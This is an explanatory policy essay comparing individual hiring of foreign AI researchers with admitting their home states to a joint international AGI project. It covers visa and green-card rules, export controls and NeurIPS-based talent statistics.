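# Hiring foreign AI researchers one by one or admitting their home states to a joint AI project

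## What is the choice between hiring researchers and admitting their states?

Countries that plan a joint project to build the most advanced artificial intelligence can get foreign researchers in two ways. The project, or a company working for it, can hire them one at a time, with a contract and usually a visa. Alternatively, the sponsoring governments can admit a researcher's home state as a member. That state then pays a share of the cost and gets votes, access or profits in return. A project can do both. It is an open question whether admitting a state brings in researchers whom hiring would miss.

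Aravind Srinivas's career shows that hiring alone can bring in a foreign researcher's work years before the researcher gets permanent residence. Srinivas graduated from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, worked as a research scientist at OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, then left and founded Perplexity AI in 2022. In a 2024 post quoted by Firstpost, Srinivas reported having waited about three years for a green card, the American permit for permanent residence. Business Today (2025) reported that Srinivas was still waiting that January.

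Suppose a joint project had contracted its research to OpenAI in those years, and India had joined the project. India would have brought money and perhaps a promise not to build a rival system, and it would have gained a vote. The project would have had Srinivas's research whether or not India joined.

Membership might still matter to someone in that position, because a job at a laboratory does not guarantee permission to work on its best model. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered any foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own employees. Citizens of the closest American allies got no exemption. *Anthropic disables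 Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quoted the policy expert Dean Ball's complaint that the ban applied to Britain along with everyone else. The government lifted the order on 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). An agreement between governments could in principle have protected members' citizens from the order, which an employment contract could not do.

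### The laboratory and the joint project

A frontier AI laboratory is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. To train a model, a lab runs huge amounts of text and other data through a neural network on a very large number of specialised chips, often for months, until the network's internal numbers (its "weights") produce useful behaviour. For most purposes, anyone who has a copy of the weights has the model. Researchers decide what to train, on what data and by what method, and then test the result.

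The cost of all this is one of the main reasons for bringing in governments. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that a single frontier training run cost $10 million to $100 million and that the data centre behind it cost around ten times as much. Based on past trends, Belfield expected runs to cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, which very few companies could pay for.

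In a joint project, several governments would sponsor and oversee the work together. Belfield's version is a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Besides money, the allies would contribute chip-making from the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, AI talent from Britain and Canada, and electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. In return they would want a share of the benefits and some say in decisions. Belfield expected them to have little say, because Washington would notify and consult them but make the decisions itself, although allies who disliked the result could withdraw.

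Those resources could instead go into a project without the United States. Belfield describes one that combines Dutch and East Asian chip-making with British and Canadian researchers, but rates it a distant second best, partly because the East Asian countries depend on American military protection. Many of the people such a project needed would already be working in California, and those stuck for years in the American green-card queue would be easier to recruit.

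### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI, has published an unusually concrete plan for a US-led project. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought modelled the plan on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day.

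The plan has nine founding members. Five are the members of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Forethought picks them because they already have arrangements for sharing secrets. It includes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because their industries are essential for making advanced chips, which gives them bargaining power. Taiwan is also important in chip-making, but it is not a founder because leaving it out makes China more likely to take part. China may join later, but Forethought presumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder.

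Neither criterion concerns researchers. Forethought counts access to foreign talent among the benefits to the United States, but no country qualifies as a founder because of its talent. A country could train a large share of the world's AI researchers and still not qualify.

Ownership and votes go together. The equity divides as follows:

| Holder | Share | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Invests in proportion to its share |
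| The other eight founders, together | 15% | Invest in proportion to their shares |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% | Receive it without buying; half goes equally to each country, half by population |
| Non-founding members | 23% | Buy it in stages; companies may buy but get no vote |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These include which company gets the development contract, what goals and limits the AI has, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and whether to turn away a country that wants to join. The United States can't pass a major decision alone, but it can block one, as can any four founders. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds required.

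The project would also have physical safeguards. Half of its computing power would be located outside the United States, leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and, if technically feasible, each founder would hold one part of the encrypted weights.

India could join the project as a non-founding member by accepting its rules and buying equity with money, goods or services. It would agree not to train any model using more than 10^27 arithmetic operations without the project's approval. In return, it would get votes and profits in proportion to its stake, the right to buy frontier chips and, if it contributed more than 1% of the investment, a seat on the board.

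But India could get much of what the plan offers without joining. A country in good standing, meaning one that does no unapproved frontier training and attacks no member, gets limited access to the project's models, trade in AI products, promises about its sovereignty and a share of the reserved equity. India has more than a sixth of the world's population, so its share would be a little under 1% of the whole project.

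Forethought's draft treaty has no clause on visas, security clearances or jobs for members' citizens. It also has the project contract development out to one or more existing companies. So an Indian researcher at a Californian laboratory could have the same employer, visa and place in the green-card queue after India joined. A real treaty might well cover these things, and Forethought describes its plan as closer to work in progress than to its usual publications, with many specifics that are probably wrong. But negotiators would have to agree on access for a country's researchers as well as on the country's membership.

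### The permissions a foreign researcher needs

A work visa lets a foreigner work in the host state for a limited time. American technology companies widely use the H-1B, a visa for jobs that require highly specialised knowledge. Anthropic had 219 H-1B beneficiaries approved between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to government data cited in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026).

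Permanent residence lets the holder stay and work indefinitely without becoming a citizen. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, has described how American AI employers commonly hire non-citizens on temporary visas and sponsor others for permanent residence (a green card). Naturalisation is the last step, when a resident becomes a citizen of the host state.

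A person with the right to live and work in a country may still not be allowed to see classified information. A security clearance is a government's decision, after an investigation, to allow someone to receive it. The United States ordinarily gives clearances only to its own citizens, but it can make exceptions through a narrow permit called a Limited Access Authorization. Most ordinary commercial AI work is unclassified, so clearance is not an obstacle there, but it would become one if governments classified the joint project.

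An export licence is a government's permission to send controlled goods or technology to a foreign destination. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". The regulation, quoted in Harvard Law Review, treats the technology as exported to the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee. The government did not publish its legal basis for the June 2026 order, but Lawfare judged these export regulations the most likely one.

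### Birth, citizenship and residence

People who write about "foreign" researchers often confuse birthplace, citizenship and residence. In coverage of the June order, for example, the headline of International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* attributed the exclusion of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher at Anthropic, to his not being American. The article itself reported that Karpathy had a green card and that the order did not apply to him.

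A researcher's country of birth matters mainly in the queue for permanent residence. The United States caps each country's share of employment-based green cards at 7%, and it assigns applicants to countries by place of birth. The cap delays even the strongest candidates. Open Magazine's *America’s Fast Lane for Indian Talent is Running Out of Road* (2026) warned in September that Indians might use up the year's allocation in EB-1, the category that includes people of extraordinary ability, by the end of the month.

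Researchers who have naturalised are no longer in the immigration queue. Sriram Krishnan, whom Donald Trump named as a senior adviser on AI in December 2024, was born and educated in India. He came to the United States in 2007 on an L-1 visa, which is for transfers within a company, and became a citizen in 2016, according to Axios' *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage* (2024). A survey of birthplaces or first degrees would count him as Indian, but he would join a joint project as an American, so India's membership would not affect his eligibility.

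Foreign citizenship triggers the clearance and export rules, and it can last a whole career. Kai Chen, a Canadian researcher at OpenAI, had lived in the United States for 12 years when the government refused Chen a green card in April 2025, according to a colleague's post reported in Aaj TV's *Canadian OpenAI researcher denied US green card, says scientist* (2025). Canada would be a founding member under Forethought's plan. Citizenship also matters for a prediction by the AI critic Gary Marcus, reported by Kahn, that the June order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to go back to China. The order may well have unsettled all of them, but it did not legally apply to those who had become US citizens.

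A researcher who lives abroad needs a visa to come, an employer with an office nearby, or a way to work remotely. The export rules apply even to an American citizen in Bengaluru, because sending controlled technology out of the United States is an export regardless of who receives it.

The difference between the categories is clearest when they assign the same person to different countries. A researcher who was born in Chennai, became a Canadian citizen and now works in San Francisco on a temporary visa counts as Indian in the green-card queue but as Canadian under the deemed-export rule. If membership in the joint project helped with access to restricted models, this researcher would benefit only if Canada joined, whether or not India did.

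### Additional talent

Additional talent is research work that the project gets because a state joined and would not have got by hiring. Identifying it means finding the researchers who would contribute if their state joined but not if the project tried to hire them.

Work counts as additional only if it would not have happened without the state's membership. If an engineer in Bengaluru starts work for the project a month after India joins, but would have taken the same job from a foreign office a year earlier, India's membership has added nothing. If a scientist at a government institute cannot leave without the state's permission, and the state would give it only as a member of the project, all of that scientist's work is additional. An Indian citizen in California might already have a job at the laboratory but not be allowed to work with its best model until India joins and an exemption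 follows. The exemption makes additional work possible without adding anyone to the payroll, so it is better to count work than people.

It is hard to decide what hiring could have achieved. The United States could have given Kai Chen a green card at any time on its own authority, without a treaty with Canada. If Canada joined a project and the United States then relaxed its rules for Canadians, it would therefore be unclear whether membership should get the credit.

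There is a case for counting researchers as a gain from membership even if the host state could have hired them without it. Governments often do as part of a bargain what they would never do alone, and the host state would still gain the researchers. But it would have given up votes and equity for something it could have had without giving up either. Comparing membership with the best hiring policy that the host state could adopt by itself is therefore a stricter and fairer test. Gains that depend on the host state's own reluctance to admit people should be counted separately, because a change in its visa or export rules would eliminate them.

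## Where do leading AI researchers come from, and where do they work?

Any estimate of how much talent a country's membership would add has to start from where its researchers work now. If most of its best researchers already work in California, a joint project based there can hire them whatever their government does. If they have stayed at home, the project has to open an office near them or persuade them to move, and their government's membership could matter more.

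Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI researchers, so analysts mostly count authors at NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), one of the field's most selective. They record where each author works now and use the country of the author's first degree as a proxy for country of origin.

### China's rise at NeurIPS

MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, began the longest-running count of leading AI researchers with a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 29% of them earned their first degree in China, 20% in the United States and 17% in Europe. But 59% worked at American institutions, compared with 11% at Chinese and 10% at European ones. American universities and companies recruited that majority through ordinary admissions and hiring, without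 any agreement between governments.

MacroPolo repeated the count for NeurIPS 2022 in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). China's share of first degrees had jumped to 47%. Researchers had become less mobile, with 42% working outside their country of origin, down 13 percentage points from 2019. The United States was still by far the leading workplace for researchers MacroPolo placed in roughly the top 2%.

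After MacroPolo closed in 2025, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued its series in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. They traced more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025, about 40% of the total, and found that China had overtaken the United States in the number who work there.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
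| First degree from China | 29% | 46–47% | 57% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42–46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27–28% | 41% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, share who stayed in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The 2022 figures are given as ranges because published accounts of the same survey differ slightly. The 2025 figures come from a different kind of sample. MacroPolo drew authors at random, whereas the new edition used career histories that authors entered on OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions. According to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026), AI tools processed the histories and people checked the results. If researchers in some countries fill in their histories more carefully than researchers elsewhere, the shares will be wrong by an unknown amount.

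However, a separate analysis of the same conference, published in The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent*, produced similar figures. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, it found that half of the presenting researchers had started out in China, nearly 70% of those with a Chinese first degree had stayed there, and about 37% of top researchers worked in China. City AM also reported that nearly half of China's researchers were still students, compared with around 30% in the West. Many people in China's total have therefore not yet chosen an employer, and a foreign laboratory could still recruit them.

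Movement between countries still favours the United States, which had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in the 2025 sample, while China had a net loss of 1,729. Both figures include moves made before 2025. The American figure is roughly the number of authors who work in the United States (34% of the sample) minus the number with American first degrees (13%). Since 89% of the American-trained authors stayed in the country, about two-thirds of the authors working there must have taken their first degree abroad.

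A large part of that foreign-trained group is Chinese. Chinese researchers made up 38% of top researchers at American organisations in 2022, according to Paulson Institute data cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The Carnegie Endowment found that this share had risen by four points by 2025.

Only about a quarter of the authors work outside the United States and China. These are the researchers a joint project without either country could draw on at home. South Korea keeps 77% of the researchers it trains, second only to the United States, and its technical university KAIST rose twelve places to third in the ranking of institutions. Two Singaporean universities entered the top twenty. Europe, by contrast, keeps only 60% of the researchers it trains, and ETH Zurich and Oxford both dropped out of the top thirty.

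Europe's low rate has an upside for a project based there, because many of the European-trained researchers who left are presumably still citizens of European countries and could come back without a visa. The project would need to offer them good enough work and pay, but it wouldn't need any more governments to join.

### India's two rankings

India has a small presence at NeurIPS. No Indian institution ranked in the top thirty in 2022 or 2025, and India's share of authors fell by two percentage points between those years. But in counts of the wider AI workforce, India ranks second, behind the United States.

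The largest of these counts is *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) by Interface, a European think tank on technology policy. It uses data from Revelio Labs, a company that collects public professional profiles. Out of 616 million people, Interface identified about 1.6 million AI professionals and sorted them into three tiers. Tier 0 covers people who know about AI but work in non-technical or neighbouring jobs. Tier 1 covers software developers and data scientists who do not build advanced AI. Tier 2 covers those who research, develop or apply deep learning, the technique behind current frontier models. India has the most people in Tiers 0 and 1, and the United States has the most in Tier 2, though by a shrinking margin.

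By this count India has over 16% of the world's AI workforce. People with Indian degrees also make up a growing part of the workforce elsewhere:

| Share of AI workforce with an Indian degree | April 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 15.6% | 19.0% |
| European Union | 7.7% | 8.3% |
| Ireland | 21.9% | 29.8% |
| United Arab Emirates | 28.2% | 33.4% |

The direction is the same everywhere, but the exact numbers may be unreliable. Interface sorted the profiles with a language model whose results matched human judgement in 80 of 100 test cases. Its figures for India also seem inconsistent. It counts more than 207,000 AI professionals in Bengaluru, but India's 16% share of the 1.6 million total is only about 256,000. That would put about four-fifths of the country's AI workforce in one city, which seems unlikely given the large technology industries in Hyderabad, Delhi and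 Pune.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers a narrower group. It uses data from Zeki, a company that identifies people outside China by the research, datasets and new models they have produced. The United States had 220,520 top "authors and inventors" in 2025, India 50,460, Germany 48,520, Britain 34,370 and Canada 31,450. India therefore ranks second by output as well as by job title, but only 18.5% of its group hold a doctorate, against 42% in the United States. A much looser measure counts the skills people list. ETV Bharat's *India Holds World’s 2nd Largest AI Talent Pool* (2026), citing the same index, reported that LinkedIn members in India list AI skills three times as often as the global average, the highest rate anywhere.

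India also had the largest net outflow of any country in Stanford's data, at −16.9 in 2025, compared with −7.1 for Canada and −2.4 for Germany. The figures have no stated unit, but they are twelve-month rolling averages and each is a multiple of one-twelfth, so they appear to be people per month. If so, India had a net loss of about 200 top researchers and inventors over the year, only 0.4% of its total.

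India lost more researchers earlier in their careers. In 2019 nearly all NeurIPS authors with Indian first degrees had gone abroad, and in 2022 only a fifth worked in India, according to MacroPolo. A project could therefore hire most of India's best-published researchers abroad without India's help. India's membership might mainly add people still at home, a very large group with many more software engineers than leading researchers. They could be valuable, since frontier laboratories need a lot of engineering, but a project shouldn't expect India to rank as high in research as it does in the workforce tables.

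### Chinese researchers who stayed, and those who never came

From 2018, Chinese scientists in the United States faced visa delays, talk of a total ban on Chinese students, and a series of espionage prosecutions, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the government had racially profiled them. Many observers expected Chinese scientists to return to China in large numbers.

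The 2019 sample of 675 authors included 100 AI researchers with Chinese first degrees who worked or studied at American institutions. Six years later, Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where each of them was. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere.

Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. More than half of the company employees worked at the seven largest American technology firms, and three of the 87 had founded start-ups. The share who stayed matches the older pattern, in which around 90% of Chinese students who earned American doctorates stayed in the United States long term.

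Because the group had only 100 people, the true stay rate could plausibly be from about 79% to 92%. Even 79% would be high, given that the period included a pandemic, a trade war and a boom in Chinese AI. But the follow-up ended in 2025, before the June 2026 order against foreign staff.

The ten who left were also unusually important, so the 10% figure understates the loss. Two founded companies, two became leaders at large Chinese technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, returned to China and in 2023 started Moonshot AI, a near-frontier laboratory. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and many American start-ups build on its Kimi models.

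Unhappy researchers sometimes change employers without leaving the country. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher at Anthropic, left partly because of the company's public statements about China as a security threat, to which Yao objected. Metz and Tan report in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* that Yao went to Google. A joint project that could draw on several American companies would not have lost Yao.

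The follow-up covered only people who had already arrived, and the evidence on new arrivals is much less favourable to the United States. In 2019, 56% of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees worked or studied at American institutions and 37% at Chinese ones. By 2025, 69% were working in China. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the change to better industry jobs in China and tighter American visa rules.

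In 2019, Chinese-trained researchers at American institutions made up about 15% of all authors in the sample. Combining the later figures gives roughly 14% for 2025. Their number has probably risen considerably, because the conference accepted four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. Over the same period, Chinese-trained researchers working in China went from about 11% of all authors to about 39%. China's growth came almost entirely from additional researchers who stayed in the country.

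Other data suggest that the inflow has since weakened. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89% between 2017 and 2025, and by 80% in the last year. The country's net gain fell from a peak of about 325 people a month in 2022 to 26 in 2025, assuming these figures are monthly, as India's are. Interface found that the share of the American AI workforce with Chinese degrees fell from 10.6% to 7.7% between April 2024 and September 2025, and that arrivals of new Chinese students were down 26% in a year. The NeurIPS figures would not show this drop yet, because new students take several years to appear in the author lists.

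The 7.7% figure does not necessarily contradict Carnegie's finding that the Chinese share of elite researchers in the United States rose by four points, because the two describe different groups over different periods. The Chinese share of the workforce can also fall simply because the number of Indians rose. But Interface's figure for Indians is hard to explain, since it rose by more than three points in seventeen months, in a large workforce, while few people were moving to the country. Some of the rise may come from changes in who keeps an online profile.

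Individual hiring works very well for the Chinese researchers who came to America as students, most of whom are still there, but it reaches a shrinking share of those who graduate in China each year. To recruit the others, a project would have to attract them away from a country with plenty of good AI jobs or deal with the Chinese government.

### The staff of the frontier laboratories

A joint project would recruit from the few companies that train frontier models, or contract the work out to them. Very little is known about where their researchers come from.

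The best-known example is Meta, the owner of Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg's June 2025 memo announcing its new superintelligence laboratory named 11 researchers who were joining. All 11 were immigrants who had studied in other countries, and seven were born in China, according to Metz and Tan. Eleven recruits picked out for an announcement are a poor guide to a whole company. On a leaked list of the laboratory's initial team, 50% were Chinese, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Washington Post article by Ma.

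The share is far lower at OpenAI. The same summary cites an analysis by The Economist, which found that only 15% of the people credited with work on GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, had a degree from a Chinese university. That is less than half the Chinese share among NeurIPS authors in the United States, even though The Economist counted any degree and the NeurIPS figure counted only first degrees. The conference figures are therefore a poor guide to OpenAI's staff, although some of the gap could arise because the credits for a commercial model may include many engineers and product staff who would never write a conference paper.

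The most thorough study of a single laboratory covers DeepSeek, in China. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, examined the 356 people credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers, up to the V4 model of April 2026. More than half had never worked or studied outside China, so no American employer or university had had the chance to keep them. Most of those who had trained in the United States returned to China, and the length of their stay did not predict whether they would.

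Sheehan and Zhuang followed a group of people who were already in the United States and found that 87% stayed. Hoover found that most of the American-trained DeepSeek authors went home, but it started with the staff of a company in China, where anyone who had trained in America was likely to be a returnee. The two findings can both be true, but only Sheehan and Zhuang's method gives a stay rate.

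Visa records do not show how many foreign AI researchers a company hires. Meta had about 6,300 H-1B work visa approvals in 2025, but these cover every kind of skilled job in the company.

### What degrees and papers leave out

Membership in a joint project would presumably benefit a state's citizens, but none of the main datasets records citizenship, so they use the country of a researcher's first degree instead. Interface defends this on the grounds that only about 8% of bachelor's students in rich countries study abroad. The error varies greatly by country, however, because foreigners make up less than 0.5% of undergraduates in India and 4% in the United States, but 18% in Britain and as much as 28% in Australia and New Zealand. Britain, Australia and New Zealand would be founding members under Forethought's plan for a US-led project, so a count by degree would credit them with many researchers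 who are citizens of other countries.

The opposite mistake also occurs. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li grew up in Sichuan and studied at Princeton, according to 凤凰网. Because her first degree is American, she would be classified as American in a count of this kind, but as Chinese in a count by birthplace. MacroPolo confused education with nationality when it described the 42% of authors working abroad in 2022 as "foreign nationals", since it had recorded where they studied, not their citizenship.

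One of the few figures based on citizenship comes from the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), which found that nearly half of the people earning AI-relevant doctorates in the United States were non-citizens at graduation. Many of those who stay will get green cards and some will naturalise, so the share of foreigners among mid-career researchers should be lower.

Conference papers are also a doubtful guide to frontier work. Google ranked first among institutions at NeurIPS in 2022, but by 2025 Peking University, Tsinghua University and KAIST held the top three places. In the same year companies produced 87 of the world's notable AI models and universities produced one, according to data from the research group Epoch AI in Stanford's report. The United States produced 50 notable models and China 30, even though more NeurIPS authors worked in China. A researcher can also work for both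 a company and a university. Kaiming He, whose work on very deep neural networks underlies most modern systems, has tenure at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind, and a table with one employer per person can show only one of them.

The compilers have known about these problems from the start. MacroPolo (2019) called for further measures, such as citation counts, other conferences and machine-learning contests. Even estimates of the field's size depend on how AI researchers are defined. Digital Science, a company that analyses research publications, counts 14,000 active AI researchers in the United States and 51,000 in China. Stanford's figure for top authors and inventors in the United States alone is almost sixteen times Digital Science's US figure.

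For a joint project, the missing citizenship data matters more than the disagreement over totals, because the clearance and export rules treat citizens, green-card holders and people on temporary visas differently. Sheehan and Zhuang recorded employers, not immigration status, so the 87 Chinese-trained researchers who stayed in America could be almost any mixture of the three groups.

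## How many can be hired through visas and foreign offices?

Private employers in the United States can get 85,000 new H-1B visas a year, so even a joint project that hired 2,000 foreign researchers annually would need less than 3% of them. But the government awards these visas by lottery, and it makes researchers born in India and China wait years longer than everyone else for permanent residence. When an employer can't get a researcher through this system, it can often hire them in London, Zurich or Bengaluru instead.

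### The American route from student to citizen

Foreign researchers often arrive as students. After graduating, they can work for a year on the same visa through Optional Practical Training, and those with degrees in science, engineering or mathematics can work for two more. The programme has no quota. A laboratory can therefore hire a new Chinese or Indian PhD immediately and keep that person for three years.

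During those years the employer usually enters the graduate in the H-1B lottery each spring. The lottery offers 65,000 visas to all applicants and another 20,000 to people with advanced degrees, each lasting three to six years, according to Raymond's *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (2026). In the 2025 draw the government selected about 35% of eligible entries. At those odds, a graduate entered three times would have a 73% chance of being selected at least once (1 − 0.65³), and the other 27% would have to leave or find another visa.

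The odds are now much better for well-paid researchers. Since 2026 the government has given each applicant between one and four entries, with more for salaries that are higher relative to local pay for the same occupation. When it proposed the change, it estimated a 61% chance of selection for the top wage level and 15% for the lowest. Frontier laboratories pay far above the usual rate, so most of their researchers should qualify for the top level. At 61% per draw, a researcher who enters three draws has a 94% chance of being selected at least once.

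Universities, nonprofit research organisations and government research organisations don't have to enter the H-1B lottery. If governments set up the joint project as a public research institute, it could therefore hire on H-1B visas all year round. A company working under contract, as in Forethought's plan, would normally have to enter the lottery.

The strongest candidates can avoid the lottery through the O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability. It has no annual cap, lasts up to three years at first, and can be renewed for as long as the work continues. An applicant without a major international prize must meet at least three of eight criteria, which include publishing scholarly articles, judging others' work and earning a high salary. A researcher who publishes at NeurIPS, reviews papers for it and works at a frontier laboratory has a good chance of meeting these three.

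The US has separate work visas for citizens of a few countries. Canadians and Mexicans in many professions can use the TN visa, which the North American trade agreement created and which has no cap. Australians have their own quota of 10,500 visas a year, and Singaporeans and Chileans have smaller ones. Agreements between governments have therefore made hiring easier without the countries joining a research project. Canada and Australia, two of the prospective founders in Forethought's plan, already have such visas.

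A researcher needs a green card to stay permanently. The EB-1 category is for outstanding professors and researchers and for people with extraordinary ability, EB-2 is mainly for people with advanced degrees, and EB-3 is for other professionals and skilled workers. In most EB-2 and EB-3 cases, the employer must first advertise the job and satisfy the Labor Department that no qualified American is available, a procedure called PERM. The researcher can usually apply for citizenship five years after getting a green card. India and China do not allow dual citizenship, so a researcher from either country who becomes an American citizen gives up their original citizenship, along with anything a joint project might offer that country's citizens.

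### The green-card queue

US law provides about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those that go to workers' spouses and children. Each country of birth is limited to 7% of the total, or roughly 9,800. India has the same limit as Iceland, but it can get more in categories where other countries leave some unused.

Each applicant has a "priority date", generally the day the employer started the process. The State Department's *Visa Bulletin* (2026) lists every month which dates have reached the front of the queue. The table shows the November 2026 cutoffs, from NoticeWatch's *Visa Bulletin priority dates* (2026), and the wait each implies.

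| Category | Born in India | Born in mainland China | Born in most other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-1 | February 2023 (almost 4 years) | August 2023 (just over 3 years) | No queue |
| EB-2 | November 2013 (13 years) | October 2021 (5 years) | April 2025 (1½ years) |
| EB-3 | January 2014 (almost 13 years) | January 2022 (almost 5 years) | June 2024 (almost 2½ years) |

The Indian cutoffs did not move in December, according to Business Today's *US Visa Bulletin December 2026* (2026). Business Standard's *US Visa Bulletin December 2026* (2026) reported that the month's gains went mainly to family applicants, such as the siblings of American citizens.

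These waits apply to people now reaching the front of the queue. Someone who joins today may wait far longer, because the queue has grown since they joined. David Bier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated in 2023 that 1.1 million Indians were waiting for employment-based green cards, and that a new Indian applicant in EB-2 or EB-3 faced a wait of 134 years. Nobody will wait that long, since people die, leave, marry citizens or move to a faster category, but most new applicants in those two categories effectively cannot get a green card by waiting in the queue.

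Visas can also become unavailable altogether. UT Southwestern's *July 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026) listed EB-2 as unavailable to Indians, whatever their priority date. Applicants from most other countries faced no EB-2 queue then, but by November they faced one of a year and a half, so queues are no longer confined to a few large countries.

People in the green-card queue can usually keep working, because an H-1B holder can extend the visa past the normal six-year limit once the government has approved the employer's green-card petition. But their position is insecure, since losing a job can mean leaving the country and starting a company is risky. They also remain "foreign persons" under export law. A British researcher with a master's degree might leave that category in two years, while an Indian colleague with the same degree and job could remain in it for an entire career.

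### The two H-1B fees

Employers traditionally paid about $2,000 to $5,000 in government fees for an H-1B. In September 2025 President Trump issued a proclamation that added a $100,000 fee for new visas. It exempted renewals and foreigners already in the United States on student visas. Those students receive many of the new H-1Bs, and Raymond reports that few employers ever paid the $100,000 fee.

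Twenty states sued, and on 8 June 2026 federal judge Leo Sorokin (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*) ruled in their favour. He considered the fee a tax that Congress had never authorised. On 24 July an appeals court in Boston refused to suspend the ruling while it heard the government's appeal. A judge in California separately threw out the agencies' policies for collecting the fee because the agencies had broken the rules for making regulations, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*.

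In September 2026, Trump extended the blocked order to 21 September 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). The government could still win, because another judge rejected a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce. Both cases were on appeal when Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026) reported the extension.

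A second fee would affect AI laboratories more than the first. In August the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual cap, including those for graduates of American universities, whom the first fee exempted. The department relies on a law that lets it recover the cost of running the immigration system. This may be a stronger legal basis than a presidential proclamation, though opponents could object that the fee has little to do with the cost of handling one petition. IANS's *US proposes $103,265 fee for H-1B visas* (2026) reported that the department expects to raise $8.8 billion a year from 85,000 petitions.

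A frontier laboratory could easily pay this amount. If Anthropic had paid it for all 219 of its H-1B approvals since 2021, the total would have been $22.6 million, about 0.14% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. High fees might help such companies by driving other employers out of the lottery. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* mentions a reported 92% fall in H-1B registrations by large IT outsourcing firms. The fees would do more harm to start-ups and to any project that depended on a wide range of small companies.

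However, money can't protect a laboratory from a hostile government. In a securities filing before its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned that its positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such filings, so the warning is not evidence that the government has taken such action. But Rahman reports that the administration has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from PERM, which prevents their staff from starting many EB-2 and EB-3 applications. It has also proposed ending the 60-day grace period in which a foreign worker who loses a job can look for another.

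A joint project that the US government sponsored should be safer from this kind of treatment. The sponsors could also ask for the project to have its own visa quota, which Congress could grant whether or not foreign states joined.

### Visas outside the United States

A project based elsewhere would face fewer such obstacles. Britain's Global Talent visa has no cap and needs no job offer. Researchers endorsed by an approved body, such as the Royal Society, can work for any employer for up to five years and can usually settle permanently after three. The main drawback is the upfront cost. In 2025 a five-year visa cost about £5,900, mostly for access to the health service, and each family member had to pay too.

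Canada has recruited foreign workers who are already in the United States. In July 2023 it offered open work permits to H-1B holders and reached its limit of 10,000 applications in less than two days. This shows that many H-1B holders wanted an alternative, but not that 10,000 were ready to leave, because applying takes far less effort than moving. In its November 2025 budget, the government promised a faster route for H-1B holders and C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers from abroad.

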